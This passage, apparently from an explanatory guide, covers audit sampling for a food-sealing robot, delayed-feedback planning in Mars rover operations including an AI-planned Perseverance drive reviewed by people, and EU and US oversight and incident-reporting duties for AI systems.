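p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If all 60 checked jars are good, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives a quick approximation, here 5%. A 4.9% rate would still mean 27 bad jars in every 560, so the result is much weaker than "60 out of 60" sounds. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

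Stricter limits take many more checks. The last column assumes that one person has time to check six jars from each day's work, and it includes the 14-day wait for the final batch:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Days until the last result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 24 |
| 2% | 149 | 39 |
| 1% | 299 | 64 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 514 |

A robot that works at full speed has sealed 960 jars by day 24, when the kitchen can first rule out a 5% failure rate. A slower start limits the damage. Suppose the kitchen can tolerate about ten bad jars at a time. It can then set each batch so that even the highest failure rate still plausible would produce ten failures on average, check every jar, and wait for all the results before starting the next batch:

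| Start of batch | Clean results so far | Failure rate still plausible | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Day 15 | 10 | 26% | 38 |
| Day 29 | 48 | 6.1% | 165 |
| Day 47 | 213 | 1.4% | 716 |

The third batch takes five days at 40 jars a day, so its last result arrives on day 47. From then on, the kitchen can allow 560 unverified jars, and the robot can work at full speed. The slow start takes nearly seven weeks, most of it spent waiting for results. An earlier signal from further up the ladder of confirmation, such as a pressure test that shows most bad seals overnight, would shorten it, while more auditors would make little difference.

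These figures hold only if the method stays the same and the sample is random. If the supplier updates the robot's software every month, the earlier results may no longer apply, and the kitchen should go back to small batches after any change that could affect the seal. Checking jars that look doubtful is a good way to find failures, but the formula doesn't apply to those checks, so the kitchen should count them separately from the random ones.

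The check can also miss failures. If it catches only 62% of them, like the success detector in the earlier example, 60 checks that find no failures rule out only failure rates above about 7.9%.

### How Mars rover teams work with delay

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has operated rovers on Mars for more than two decades but has never been able to steer one live. A signal can take about 20 minutes to arrive, and because of the timing of radio links and work shifts, the team responds to an action about a day after it happens.

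Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, describe the routine for the rover Curiosity:

1. The team assesses the rover's condition and how the previous plan went.
2. It chooses the next activities within limits on time, energy and data.
3. It turns them into commands, then verifies and reviews them.
4. It sends the commands in the Martian morning, with spare time in case an activity runs long.
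5. The rover sends back data through orbiting spacecraft, usually several times a day.

Some of the rover's data arrives too late for the next planning shift. The team calls the last transmission that will arrive in time the "decisional pass". Activities whose results the team needs for that shift must come before the pass. After it, the rover mustn't do anything that would make those results useless, such as driving away from the rocks it has just photographed.

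When even the end-of-day data will arrive too late, the team plans a "restricted sol", a Martian day on which the rover may do only things that won't spoil the next decision. Missing data limits the plan in the same way. Bennett, a geologist on the Curiosity team, describes a day when the team had enough data to tell that the last plan had finished and the rover was safe, but not to see the ground in front of it. The team ruled out driving and touching rocks, and had the rover photograph distant terrain instead.

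In December 2025 the team running a newer rover, Perseverance, used this routine to test routes planned by AI. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude analysed images and slope data from orbit and chose the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

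People reviewed the Mars route that JPL describes as planned without human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made minor changes. Ground-level images, which the model hadn't seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Sand is a serious hazard, since the rover Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never drove again. The reviewers helped because they had different evidence from the model, and copying that is more useful than copying the number of variables in the simulation. We can infer very little about the failure rate from two successful drives, which are compatible with a rate as high as 78% by the formula for clean audits.

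The rover loses time to this routine, and JPL has been giving it more freedom where possible. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that since October 2023 onboard software has adjusted Perseverance's schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

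A kitchen can borrow the idea of the decisional pass. If the cook writes tomorrow's menu at nine, the probe reading has to arrive before then, and the robot mustn't move the soup to another container between the reading and the decision. Other parts of the routine transfer less well. Many specialists plan each rover's day, while one cook may supervise several robots. A parked rover is usually safe, so waiting only delays its work, but soup in a broken chiller gets more dangerous with time. A kitchen's version of a restricted day therefore needs a safe holding state, such as a second chiller that someone has already tested.

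### Who should own the late check

Someone needs to be responsible for the late check, with time for it in the working day and the authority to reopen a closed job or stop the robot. Preferably, this should not be the person who approved the job, because that person has a reason to hope it went well. Different people may need to check different results. The closing cook can read the soup's temperature, but the manager is more likely to hear about a customer's illness, and only the robot's manufacturer can notice that the same fault has occurred in thirty kitchens.

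European food hygiene rules already require restaurants to monitor the steps at which food can become unsafe and to keep records, whether a person or a robot chills the food.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, override it and stop it. It also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months is too short for an effect that takes a year to appear, so the owner of the check should keep the relevant records longer.

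After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 if someone has died. Because the deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, discovering slow effects sooner depends on the monitoring required by Article 72.

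These duties don't cover every robot. A robot that chills soup would probably count as high-risk only if its AI performed a safety function that needs outside assessment. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so operators need to check which date applies to them.

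The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI in general, but companies in some industries must report safety problems. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Makers and sellers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

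None of these rules specifies who should open the chiller at seven the next morning. The restaurant and the robot's supplier can settle that in their contract, along with how quickly bad results must reach the supplier and who can order every robot of the same model to stop.
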